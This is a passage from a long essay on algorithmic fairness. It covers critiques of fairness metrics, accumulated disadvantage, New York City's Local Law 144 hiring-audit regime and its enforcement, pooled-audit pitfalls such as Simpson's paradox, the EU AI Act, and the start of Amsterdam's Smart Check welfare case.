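All of these gaps could be accurate, but the data cannot show which one is fair to Jamal. Hu argues that people choose the adjustment that produces a result they already consider just, and wonders what the causal reasoning has added. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, adds that path-specific methods assume the analyst already knows the correct diagram.

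The need to choose which routes are unfair therefore supports a large part of the critics' case. If two people can apply the method correctly to the same facts and disagree about whether there is discrimination, the method does not define discrimination. Kusner and colleagues were open about this, introducing their verdict on Berkeley with the words "our judgment". But they did not concede that race and sex cannot appear in a diagram at all. Someone can accept that fairness is a moral question and still think that arrows are a useful way to describe how segregation affects hiring.

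Two people who disagree about the hypothetical employer can at least use a diagram to see that they disagree about the route through school, not about whether the managers are prejudiced. Hu accepts that diagrams might help public debate, but would start by asking what results a racially just procedure should produce.

But Hu goes too far in suggesting that the health Black Americans would have had in some other world is irrelevant even to deciding how to improve their health. To choose a remedy, people need to know what effect it would have. Kohler-Hausmann endorses the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's version of this point, that causal knowledge separates effective strategies from ineffective ones. For example, if the invented employer's gap comes from its preference for School A, training its managers not to be prejudiced will leave the gap at 24 points.

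## Accumulated disadvantage and the limits of measurement, 2019–2026

A fairness metric usually describes a single decision by one institution, but inequality builds up over decades. A child who goes to a poor school may get into a weaker college, start in a worse job and have less money to pass on to their own children. Every college and employer could treat people with the same record alike and still leave the gap as wide as before. Since 2019, critics have argued that fairness metrics miss this process. Other researchers have replied that they can measure it with better data.

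Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that researchers studying algorithmic discrimination have copied the weaknesses of American anti-discrimination law, including the search for a culprit. The legal scholar Alan Freeman complained in 1978 that courts made victims trace their harm to particular blameworthy people, which kept the law from addressing wider social conditions. Hoffmann thinks computer scientists now look for bad data or a bad algorithm in much the same way.

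Measuring race and sex separately can also hide discrimination. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with White women. Demographic parity can fail in the same way. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men apply to an employer, which hires 50% of the Black men and of the White women but only 10% of the Black women and of the White men. The employer hires 30% of each race and 30% of each sex, so it meets demographic parity on both.

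Checking combinations of race and sex would reveal this, but small groups produce unreliable figures. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard metrics often flag differences in small groups that are only noise, while fixed thresholds miss real differences in large ones. Ferrara's method calculates the smallest disparity an auditor could detect in a group of a given size. Larger samples would not answer Hoffmann's objection that adding categories does not explain how institutions came to rank them.

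Hoffmann also objects that researchers concentrate on how institutions distribute rights, opportunities and resources. The objection draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who criticised theories of justice for neglecting the institutions that hold decision-making power and set standards for everyone. Designers who leave a ramp out of a building, for example, treat walking as normal and exclude people who could do the work inside. Atoosa Kasirzadeh took up this argument in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022), urging researchers to look beyond local questions of distribution.

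Equal error rates can still have unequal effects. If a tool wrongly flags the same share of rich and poor people, the rich are more likely to have the time and money to contest the decision. An analyst could also measure that by counting successful appeals. Hoffmann does not consider the weaknesses insurmountable.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers have a similar dispute about how to reason about justice. Ideal theory describes a perfectly just society and treats departures from it as injustices. Non-ideal theory starts from an actual complaint and asks what caused it, what would help and who should act. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that most work on fairness metrics is ideal theory on a small scale, because researchers describe a fair result, such as equal selection rates, and engineers adjust the model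 to get closer to it.

Getting closer to an ideal in one respect may not make things more just. Even if race would make no difference in a just society, it does not follow that a college should ignore race now, because doing so could block policies meant to repair past discrimination. Violations of the same metric can also have different causes, which the metric does not distinguish. American universities violate demographic parity both between White and East Asian students and between White and Black students. Fazelpour and Lipton point out that East Asian students are well represented despite a history of discrimination against them, while Black students are under-represented because of past discrimination.

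Lipton and two colleagues had found a practical example in 2018, using records of applicants to a graduate programme in computer science. They studied methods that force a model to select men and women at equal rates without using the applicants' sex as an input. The model instead favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied in male-dominated subfields, where the programme most needed them, were worse off.

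Fazelpour and Lipton also ask who is responsible for making up for injustice. Ideal theorists often assume that nearly everyone does what justice requires, but an employer has to decide what to do when schools and other employers have not done so. If discrimination in schools has left some applicants less qualified, an error rate does not show how much of the damage the employer should make up for.

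The proofs that fairness metrics conflict can also be read as showing that no single institution can end every disparity by itself. A court, for example, controls only its own decisions, while the base rates come from the society around it. Fazelpour and Lipton still use ideals, but as hypotheses to test. An institution could try equal selection rates, see whether the people with complaints are better off, and change course if they are not.

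### How small advantages add up

Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, a lecture at Princeton University, used a simple model to explain how a large gap could come from discrimination that is almost invisible in any one decision. About 1% of chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were Black, compared with about 7% of those companies' workers. Suppose that it takes 20 years of good quarterly reviews to reach the top, and that managers rate White employees 2.5% higher than equally good Black employees. If each advantage builds on the last, then after 80 reviews White employees are ahead by a factor of:

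1.025⁸⁰ ≈ 7.2

With two reviews a year, a 5% advantage has nearly the same effect, since 1.05⁴⁰ ≈ 7.0.

The model depends heavily on how reviews affect a career:

| What a review does | White employees' advantage after 80 reviews |
|---|---|
| Raises an employee's standing by a percentage of its current level | 7.2 times |
| Raises it by a percentage of its starting level | 3 times |
| Counts towards an average of all 80 | 1.025 times |

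The first row is realistic if a good review brings a more important project, which makes the next good review easier to get, and less realistic if earlier reviews don't affect later ones.

The model also assumes that people's chances of promotion are proportional to their scores. Companies are more likely to promote whoever ranks highest, in which case a much smaller advantage can be enough. If scores follow a bell curve, White employees score half a standard deviation higher on average, and one Black employee in 10,000 scores high enough for the top job, then about six White employees in 10,000 would too. But if the company promoted by seniority, biased reviews would make no difference.

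Counting promotions instead of scores avoids both assumptions. Suppose there are ten promotions between the entry level and the top, and that at each one the rate for Black employees is 82% of the rate for White employees. If both groups stay at the company equally long, a Black recruit's chance of reaching the top, relative to a White recruit's, is:

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14, or about one-seventh

The company would satisfy the four-fifths rule in every round and still end up with a sevenfold gap. A metric that followed each year's recruits through their whole careers would reveal the gap.

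Narayanan estimates that detecting a 2.5% difference would take tens of thousands of reviews. That is more than most outside researchers can get, but a company that reviews 10,000 employees every quarter produces 40,000 reviews a year. Interpreting the difference would be harder than detecting it, because the company could say that its White employees had done slightly better work. To test that claim, an investigator would need a separate measure of performance, much as Obermeyer and colleagues needed a separate measure of health.

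None of this shows that biased reviews caused the actual gap, though Narayanan thinks discrimination probably accounts for all of it. Some chief executives come from outside the company, and those promoted from within joined decades ago, when the workforce may have been different. But the model does show that finding no significant bias in one round of reviews is weak evidence that a company treats people equally.

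Narayanan therefore questions the usual null hypothesis, under which researchers assume there is no discrimination until the evidence shows otherwise. They could instead presume that a gap like this one comes from discrimination and expect anyone who disagrees to show that it doesn't. Disparate impact law already shifts the burden of proof to employers in a similar way.

### The pay gap at Uber

Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million American Uber drivers. Women earned about 7% less per hour than men. The researchers, several of whom worked for Uber, attributed the whole gap to men having more experience on the platform, working in different places and driving faster.

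Narayanan objects that an earlier version of the study mentioned only in passing that women were 2.7 times as likely as men to leave the platform. Drivers who leave sooner gain less experience. Suppose drivers earn $20 an hour in their first year and $22 in their second, and all work the same hours. Each year 100 men and 100 women start, but only 60 men and 20 women stay for a second year. At any time the men average $20.75 an hour and the women $20.33, and experience explains the entire difference. If harassment by passengers drove many of the women away, that explanation would still be correct, but it would leave out the harassment, which is the most important fact.

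The other two factors have the same problem. Narayanan suggests that women may avoid some areas because they are unsafe, and that passengers may give lower ratings to women who drive fast. Neither he nor the researchers had the harassment complaints needed to check this. The published version of the study attributes where people drive to "preferences and constraints", which at least allows for limits that women did not choose.

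Cook and colleagues answered a narrower question, finding evidence that Uber's software did not pay women less than men for the same driving. But someone who wanted to close the gap might conclude from the three factors that women should drive faster. To learn whether to work on passengers' behaviour instead, they would need complaint records and interviews with women who had left Uber.

Uber controls most of those records. Narayanan once nearly worked for the company on a study of whether its trip data could identify passengers. He later realised that Uber wanted to cite the privacy risk to avoid giving the data to regulators.

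### Changing what surrounds the decision

In 2021, Green tried to turn such criticisms into a method, called "substantive" algorithmic fairness. Green begins with a risk tool that never makes a mistake. The tool satisfies both error-rate parity and calibration, but the invented court could still use it to jail half of Group 1 and a fifth of Group 2. Green repeats the objection from the 2018 paper with Hu that such a court punishes people for conditions that past discrimination created.

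Green first asks whether the gap reflects a social hierarchy, such as a racial one, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary metrics are suitable. Otherwise, Green recommends two kinds of reform, and only then asks whether an algorithm could help with them.

| | What it changes | College admissions | Pretrial detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational response | Inequality that exists before the decision | Share school resources more equally | Expand education, welfare and housing, and repeal criminal laws that target minorities |
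| Structural response | What happens to people who do badly in the decision | Create more ways to live well without a degree | Detain fewer people, and respond to high risk with support |

Both responses affect the conflict between metrics. If better bus services and paid leave reduced Group 1's base rate from 50% to 20%, a tool could satisfy all the main fairness conditions at once. The conflict would remain if the court offered flagged people a ride instead of jailing them, but it would matter much less.

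There is some evidence that such reforms work. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Narayanan describes a New York City study that found many people missed court because the summons form confused them. Redesigning the form and sending text reminders greatly reduced missed court dates. Algorithms can also help, for example by finding people entitled to have their criminal records cleared. Statistical studies of police stops have also supported campaigns to end the practice of stopping and searching people in the street.

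Green's method gives less help to a judge with a hearing tomorrow. Better schools may take a generation to change who gets arrested, and county courts do not run schools. While base rates differ, the judge still has to decide which errors to accept. Support can also be scarce, as in the hospital programme Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A county with 100 free rides and 400 people who need one would have to choose who gets a ride, and comparing error rates could show whom it was overlooking.

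### Measuring social conditions

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose measuring the surrounding conditions directly. Kasirzadeh is one of the researchers. They define a social determinant as a variable that meets three requirements:

- It describes a place, institution or policy, so everyone there shares the same value.
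- Social forces, such as public investment, largely explain why it differs between places.
- If it is an average over people, nobody drew the group's boundaries according to the characteristic in question.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. An applicant's race does not, because it describes an individual. The postcode does not qualify because it is only a label, which a government cannot improve as it can school funding. The racial make-up of a district on an old redlining map does not qualify either, because the mapmakers used race to draw the district.

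Fairness researchers have often left this information out. The Adult dataset, one of their standard benchmarks, contains no addresses, and a newer set of prediction tasks based on the US census includes them in only one task.

A theorem in the paper concerns racial quotas in college admissions. Suppose 500 people from a rich region and a poor region apply for 100 places. Eighty of the 100 minority applicants and 100 of the 400 majority applicants live in the poor region. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the rich region and from 0 to 80 in the poor one, regardless of race. A college that reserves 20 places for minority applicants will admit minority applicants who score above about 67 and majority applicants who score above about 75. It selects 20% of each group, so satisfies demographic parity. But a majority applicant from the poor region needs a higher score than a minority applicant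 from the rich one.

Tang and colleagues add that this harm is less likely when regional inequality is severe. Their theorem gives conditions under which the harm must occur but does not show that it is absent otherwise, so it does not establish this claim. If the highest score in the poor region fell from 80 to 50, the two cut-offs in the example would be about 44 and 73, much further apart than before.

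They also compared people of the same race and sex who lived in different places. In California, the median income of Black women in 2023 was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. A single metric for "Black women" can hide differences this large. The areas may not have caused them, because people with low incomes often live where housing is cheap, and an index of deprivation partly reflects residents' incomes.

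Tang and colleagues examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from 2012 to 2022 in a single American healthcare system. On average, White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than White women in the least deprived areas, although the system used the same guideline everywhere. A comparison by race would miss this gap because all these women are White.

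The researchers then simulated 10,000 screenings in a poor region. With the region's existing pattern of first screenings, about 1,367 led to early detection. If women there went for screening at the same ages as women in the rich region, the number rose 7%, to about 1,461. The researchers assumed that women kept having regular screenings after the first. Tang and colleagues say the simulation does not support causal claims about what delays women in poor areas, so a health service would still have to find out whether the main obstacle was transport, cost or something else.

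They suggest a new metric, "social determinant parity", which would compare outcomes between more and less deprived areas. It has the same form as demographic parity, with neighbourhoods in place of races, so a hospital could satisfy it by discouraging women in rich areas from getting screened. Used as a diagnostic, though, it would point to conditions that someone could change.

### What better data can change

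Narayanan summed up the lecture in seven limitations of quantitative research on discrimination, and said that almost none of them was inherent. Most come from the data or from researchers' habits:

| Limitation | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Researchers assume there is no discrimination until someone proves it | Choose the starting assumption in light of other evidence |
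| Snapshot data | Records cover one system at one time | Follow people for years |
| Company data | The organisation under suspicion chooses what to release | Collect data independently |
| Explaining away | Researchers adjust for schools or neighbourhoods, which are part of how discrimination works | Study how inequality continues over time |
| Wrong place to intervene | Findings suggest changing the people harmed | Ask those people what happened |
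| Illusion of objectivity | A typical paper involves 10 to 20 subjective choices that could change the result | Have researchers with opposing views design the study together |
| Performativity | Policymakers start to define discrimination as whatever researchers measure | Give other kinds of evidence more weight |

Some studies have traced disadvantage over long periods. White Americans now have about six times as much wealth per person as Black Americans, and Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues traced this gap back to the end of slavery using data they assembled for 1860 to 2020. Another project has followed disadvantaged American children and their families for more than 20 years. It took tens of thousands of hours and covers only a few thousand families, so few researchers could do the same for a single hiring tool.

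Whether such data exist also depends on politics, because a government that does not want to find structural discrimination can make it much harder to measure. Banks et al. (2026) write that the US administration has moved to erase data needed to detect and remedy discrimination.

Even complete data would leave some questions open. Narayanan says that quantitative methods cannot resolve conflicts between values, and the question of responsibility that Fazelpour and Lipton raise involves such a conflict. Suppose a perfect study traced ten points of a 24-point hiring gap to unequal schools, eight to housing policy and six to the employer's own managers. One person might say that the employer should remove its six points and leave the rest to the government, while another might say that the employer should do more because the government has had decades to act and has not.

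## Bias audits and the authority of numbers, 2018–2026

Narayanan warned that policymakers may start to define discrimination as whatever researchers measure. Historians and sociologists had long described similar effects in engineering, accounting and policing, and their work gives reasons to expect trouble when a law makes employers calculate a fairness metric. In 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, so there is now some evidence on whether these concerns were justified.

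### Why institutions rely on numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when their own position is weak. Trusted experts can rely on their own judgement. British actuaries, for example, told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that no fixed formula could replace an experienced actuary's discretion. The US Army Corps of Engineers, by contrast, faced attacks on its dams and canals from powerful opponents and rival agencies, so from the 1930s it developed increasingly strict rules for adding up costs and benefits. Porter called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". It protects officials from accusations of favouritism, but it also restricts them, because outsiders can check the calculations.

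In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting professor Michael Power studied how auditing spread through British hospitals, universities and companies. He found that auditors often examined an organisation's quality-control procedures instead of the quality of its teaching or care. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" in the book's subtitle because they can reassure the public whether or not anything improves.

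The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) wrote about commensuration, or putting different things on a common scale. Commensuration lets strangers compare things quickly, but it leaves out whatever the scale does not measure, and some people reject the comparison itself. Espeland had studied a proposed Arizona dam that would have flooded Yavapai land. Planners tried to weigh the land against the dam's benefits, but the Yavapai denied that anything could make up for losing it.

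According to Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a crackdown on crime under President Nixon, during which police left some offences out of the records and classed others as less serious. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse when a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

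Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, argue that fairness metrics are especially likely to become poor measures once they are used as targets, because they are simple stand-ins for complicated ideas about equality and discrimination. Equal rates across groups may be a good sign when they result from careful decisions, but engineers can also produce them directly.

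One of their examples is a tool that selects patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Suppose the disease often causes no symptoms in one group, so the tool misses more cases there. Demographic parity would then require doctors to treat more people from that group, although no available evidence shows which of them would benefit. Some people would therefore suffer the side effects without benefiting from the treatment.

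Weerts and colleagues also describe a case where a constraint works. Suppose managers mark everyone in one group five points too low in their appraisals. An employer that lowers its cut-off for that group from 70 to 65 then selects the people who deserved at least 70. The adjustment works because somebody has found out what caused the gap and how large the error is. The employer could not have learned either from a target rate alone.

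### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. If the tool selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. The combined categories address the problem Crenshaw identified, that looking at race and sex separately can miss discrimination against Black women.

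The employer publishes a summary of the results on its website, including how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It also has to tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city can impose fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

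The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others. The metric is therefore a diagnostic that the law does not require anyone to act on.

The city's rules include a worked example with 23 impact ratios. Only one is below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, or 41.2%, compared with 52.2% of White men, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules allow the auditor to leave this group out because it makes up less than 2% of the data. The exemption prevents false alarms, but it can also keep the smallest groups out of the published results.

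Some tools give each candidate a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this metric can underestimate bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If men have the 20 highest scores, an employer that interviews only the top 20 candidates will still interview no women.

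Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that bases its decision 41% on a tool's score and 39% on an interview could avoid an audit by giving each 40%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should test the tool alone or the whole hiring process. The difference matters if recruiters overrule the tool more often for one group, as judges in Kentucky did with a bail tool.

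### What employers published

To find out how employers had responded, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers. In October and November 2023 the students searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
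| Had no jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

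The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors had omitted another 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of those groups were Indigenous.

Hiring tools in general may not perform this well. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

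Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are overall. Suppose that 200 employers commission audits, and half get good results and half get poor ones. If 20% of those with good results publish them, but only 1% of those with poor results do, the public will see 20 good audits and one poor one. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers in New York published selectively, but they say their findings are consistent with it.

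Employers have a financial reason to behave like this. At $1,500 a day, using one unaudited tool for a year could cost up to $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and an employer that publishes a low ratio gives plaintiffs their first piece of evidence.

This supports Campbell's prediction better than Power's. If the audits were only rituals, employers would have little reason to avoid them, since an easily obtained certificate would be good publicity. Employers that hid their results evidently thought the numbers could hurt them. The distortion also seems to come more from choosing which numbers to publish than from manipulating them, although Wright and colleagues could not check whether the published figures were accurate.

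### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who monitors public bodies' use of resources, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

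The department had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted their results. The department had not used its own workbook for such investigations or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published an audit.

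Power's description fits the department better than the employers, because the department's reviews gave reassurance that a closer look did not support. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. But with so many complaints failing to reach it and no checks on employers that stayed silent, it would have seen little evidence whether or not non-compliance was widespread.

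The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, seek technical advice and monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year. It declined to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate why it received so few complaints. The law firm WilmerHale told businesses in a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which had a new commissioner and more money and staff. It is too early to tell whether this will affect hiring audits.

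### Four million job applications

Even an honest audit that follows the rules can miss discrimination. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used screening software from the same company, pymetrics.

Applicants played online games intended to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, it recommended 58% of a job's applicants, and employers were likely to reject the rest without a person looking at their applications.

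The researchers calculated impact ratios in two ways. They first pooled all the applications, as researchers from pymetrics had done in an earlier study. They then examined each job separately and counted it as having adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of jobs produces some false alarms, so they used a stricter significance threshold to limit them.

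| | White | Hispanic | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all jobs together | 58.3% | 56.8% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Impact ratio, all jobs together | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Jobs with adverse impact on the group | 0.5% | 0.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

All the combined ratios are well above 0.8. But about one job in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants, and these jobs received 26% of all applications from Black people. The share was 15% for Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups for these jobs as often as the most successful group, it would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

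In Dunham's trade-press article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana illustrates the pattern with a tool that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The average looks balanced because the two errors cancel out. Espeland and Stevens described this danger in commensuration. In a combined ratio, a recommendation for a warehouse job counts the same as one for a finance job, even though applicants don't see the two as interchangeable.

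The study also partly tests the use of fairness metrics as constraints. Pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven models were trained with a constraint against adverse impact. Some models still had adverse impact on actual applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cannot say why, because they could not see how pymetrics had developed each model.

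Adverse impact is not in itself illegal. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, and did not know whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Most applicants had not stated their race. The data end before New York's law took effect, and they come from one company whose games differ from software that reads résumés.

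An impact ratio also cannot show whether the same people keep being rejected, because a tool could select equal shares of every group and still shut some individuals out of many jobs. Of the people who applied for ten jobs through pymetrics, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the ten results were independent. When other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the difference to reliance on a single supplier, since the pymetrics models reused a person's game results for 330 days.

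### How pooling can reverse a result

New York's guidance appears to encourage auditors to combine jobs. In its worked example, the software company gives an auditor figures from several employers, and the auditor adds them up. A small invented case shows what can go wrong:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job one | 60 of 100 = 60% | 135 of 300 = 45% | 0.75 for B |
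| Job two | 60 of 300 = 20% | 15 of 100 = 15% | 0.75 for B |
| Both together | 120 of 400 = 30% | 150 of 400 = 37.5% | 0.80 for A |

Group B does worse than group A in both jobs, with an impact ratio below the threshold in each. In the combined figures, group B does better. An auditor using those figures would report a ratio of exactly 0.80, which passes, and might mistakenly worry that group A is the disadvantaged group.

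The reversal happens because the groups mostly applied for different jobs. Three-quarters of group B applied for job one, which took almost half of its applicants, while three-quarters of group A applied for job two, which took fewer than a fifth. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and the Berkeley admissions figures are a famous example.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors examine every job separately, an approach already in American employment guidelines. But each comparison then includes fewer people. In job two, the difference between 20% and 15% is small enough to be due to chance, so by the researchers' standard only job one has adverse impact. An employer with dozens of small jobs might never have enough applicants for any one of them to reveal a consistent bias.

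An auditor can combine the evidence from both jobs while still comparing the groups within each job. If the employer had selected group B applicants at group A's rate in each job, it would have selected 180 of them for job one and 20 for job two, or 200 in total. It selected 150, which gives a ratio of 150 ÷ 200 = 0.75. This calculation uses all 800 applicants and still gives the correct ratio.

However, the figures for each job can also mislead. If recruiters had steered members of group A towards job two, a comparison within each job would miss it, just as comparing graduates of the same school misses the effect of segregated schools. Whether to compare people within a job, an employer or a whole labour market therefore depends partly on which differences the auditor considers legitimate. New York's rules make this choice through an example in a table, where few people are likely to notice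 it.

### Fairness in European law

The European Union has regulated hiring software without choosing a fairness metric. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classes such software as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks and document how the system works. The legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer, in a paper that Legal Theory Blog (2026) summarises, point out that the Act mentions fairness in its recitals, the introductory text explaining its aims, but does not require any system to be fair. The European Parliament proposed a principle of fairness, but the final text left it out. The EU's data protection law requires fairness in how organisations process personal data, not in how an AI system treats people.

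Davis and Schwemer expect fairness to get any practical meaning under the Act from harmonised standards, or from duties with other names, such as non-discrimination. Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If they include a fairness metric, a committee of specialists will have chosen it. This would be closer to what critics of formalisation fear than New York's approach, since the city at least published its formula and held two public hearings on the rules.

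The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, reported that month that a political agreement had postponed them while officials finished the standards and guidance. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the duties for systems such as hiring tools apply by December 2027. Europe therefore has no compliance record to compare with New York's.

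The Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what could go wrong and how people can seek redress. This covers more of the policy problem than an impact ratio does. But Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups only "where appropriate", and a written assessment is harder for an outsider to check than a ratio.

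### Something to contest

Ragnedda and Ruiu call one danger of audits "bias laundering". An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor's approval then gives the choice unearned authority, even if the auditor doesn't intend this. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose that auditors also ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest its decisions. Asking who defined the problem might have drawn attention to the choice of cost as the hospital algorithm's target.

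There is little evidence yet that audits close debate in this way. Dunham writes that most companies get a report that their tool passed and then move on, but gives no figures. In New York, most of the employers that Wright and colleagues examined had no published audit result to cite in their defense.

The case for publishing numbers is that outsiders can use them. Wright and colleagues criticise the law heavily but think it can make employers measure results, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. This modest result may not have reduced discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for human decisions.

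Other outsiders have used the numbers better than job seekers have. The Comptroller's staff could find 17 potential violations because the audits were public. Bommasani and colleagues could challenge the reassuring combined figures for pymetrics because the company had given them the underlying records and agreed not to edit or veto their research. Porter's account allows for this, since opponents can check the numbers an institution uses to protect itself.

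A published ratio is therefore more useful when the counts behind it are public too. If New York required a table for each job, an applicant's lawyer or a journalist could detect a reversal like the one in the invented example. However, more revealing figures would give employers a stronger reason not to publish. To address this, Wright and colleagues would define the tools the law covers by their purpose, so that employers could not exempt themselves by changing how much weight they say a score has. They would also collect all the audits in one public place.

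They also suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and carrying on as before. But it would also make the ratio a target as well as a measurement, and an employer can raise its ratio by choosing carelessly among the applicants it used to reject. Requiring employers to justify a low ratio, as disparate impact law can, would remove some of the pressure to do this, but the city would have to review the justifications.

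## What happened when public bodies tried to make systems fair, 2019–2026

New York's law makes employers publish a fairness metric but does not require them to act on it. Amsterdam went further with its welfare system. It chose a metric, found that its algorithm did badly on it, corrected the algorithm and tried the new version on real applicants.

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, which Amsterdam called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the MIT Technology Review story. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran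 the tests and returned the totals.

### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or turn up at their home, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

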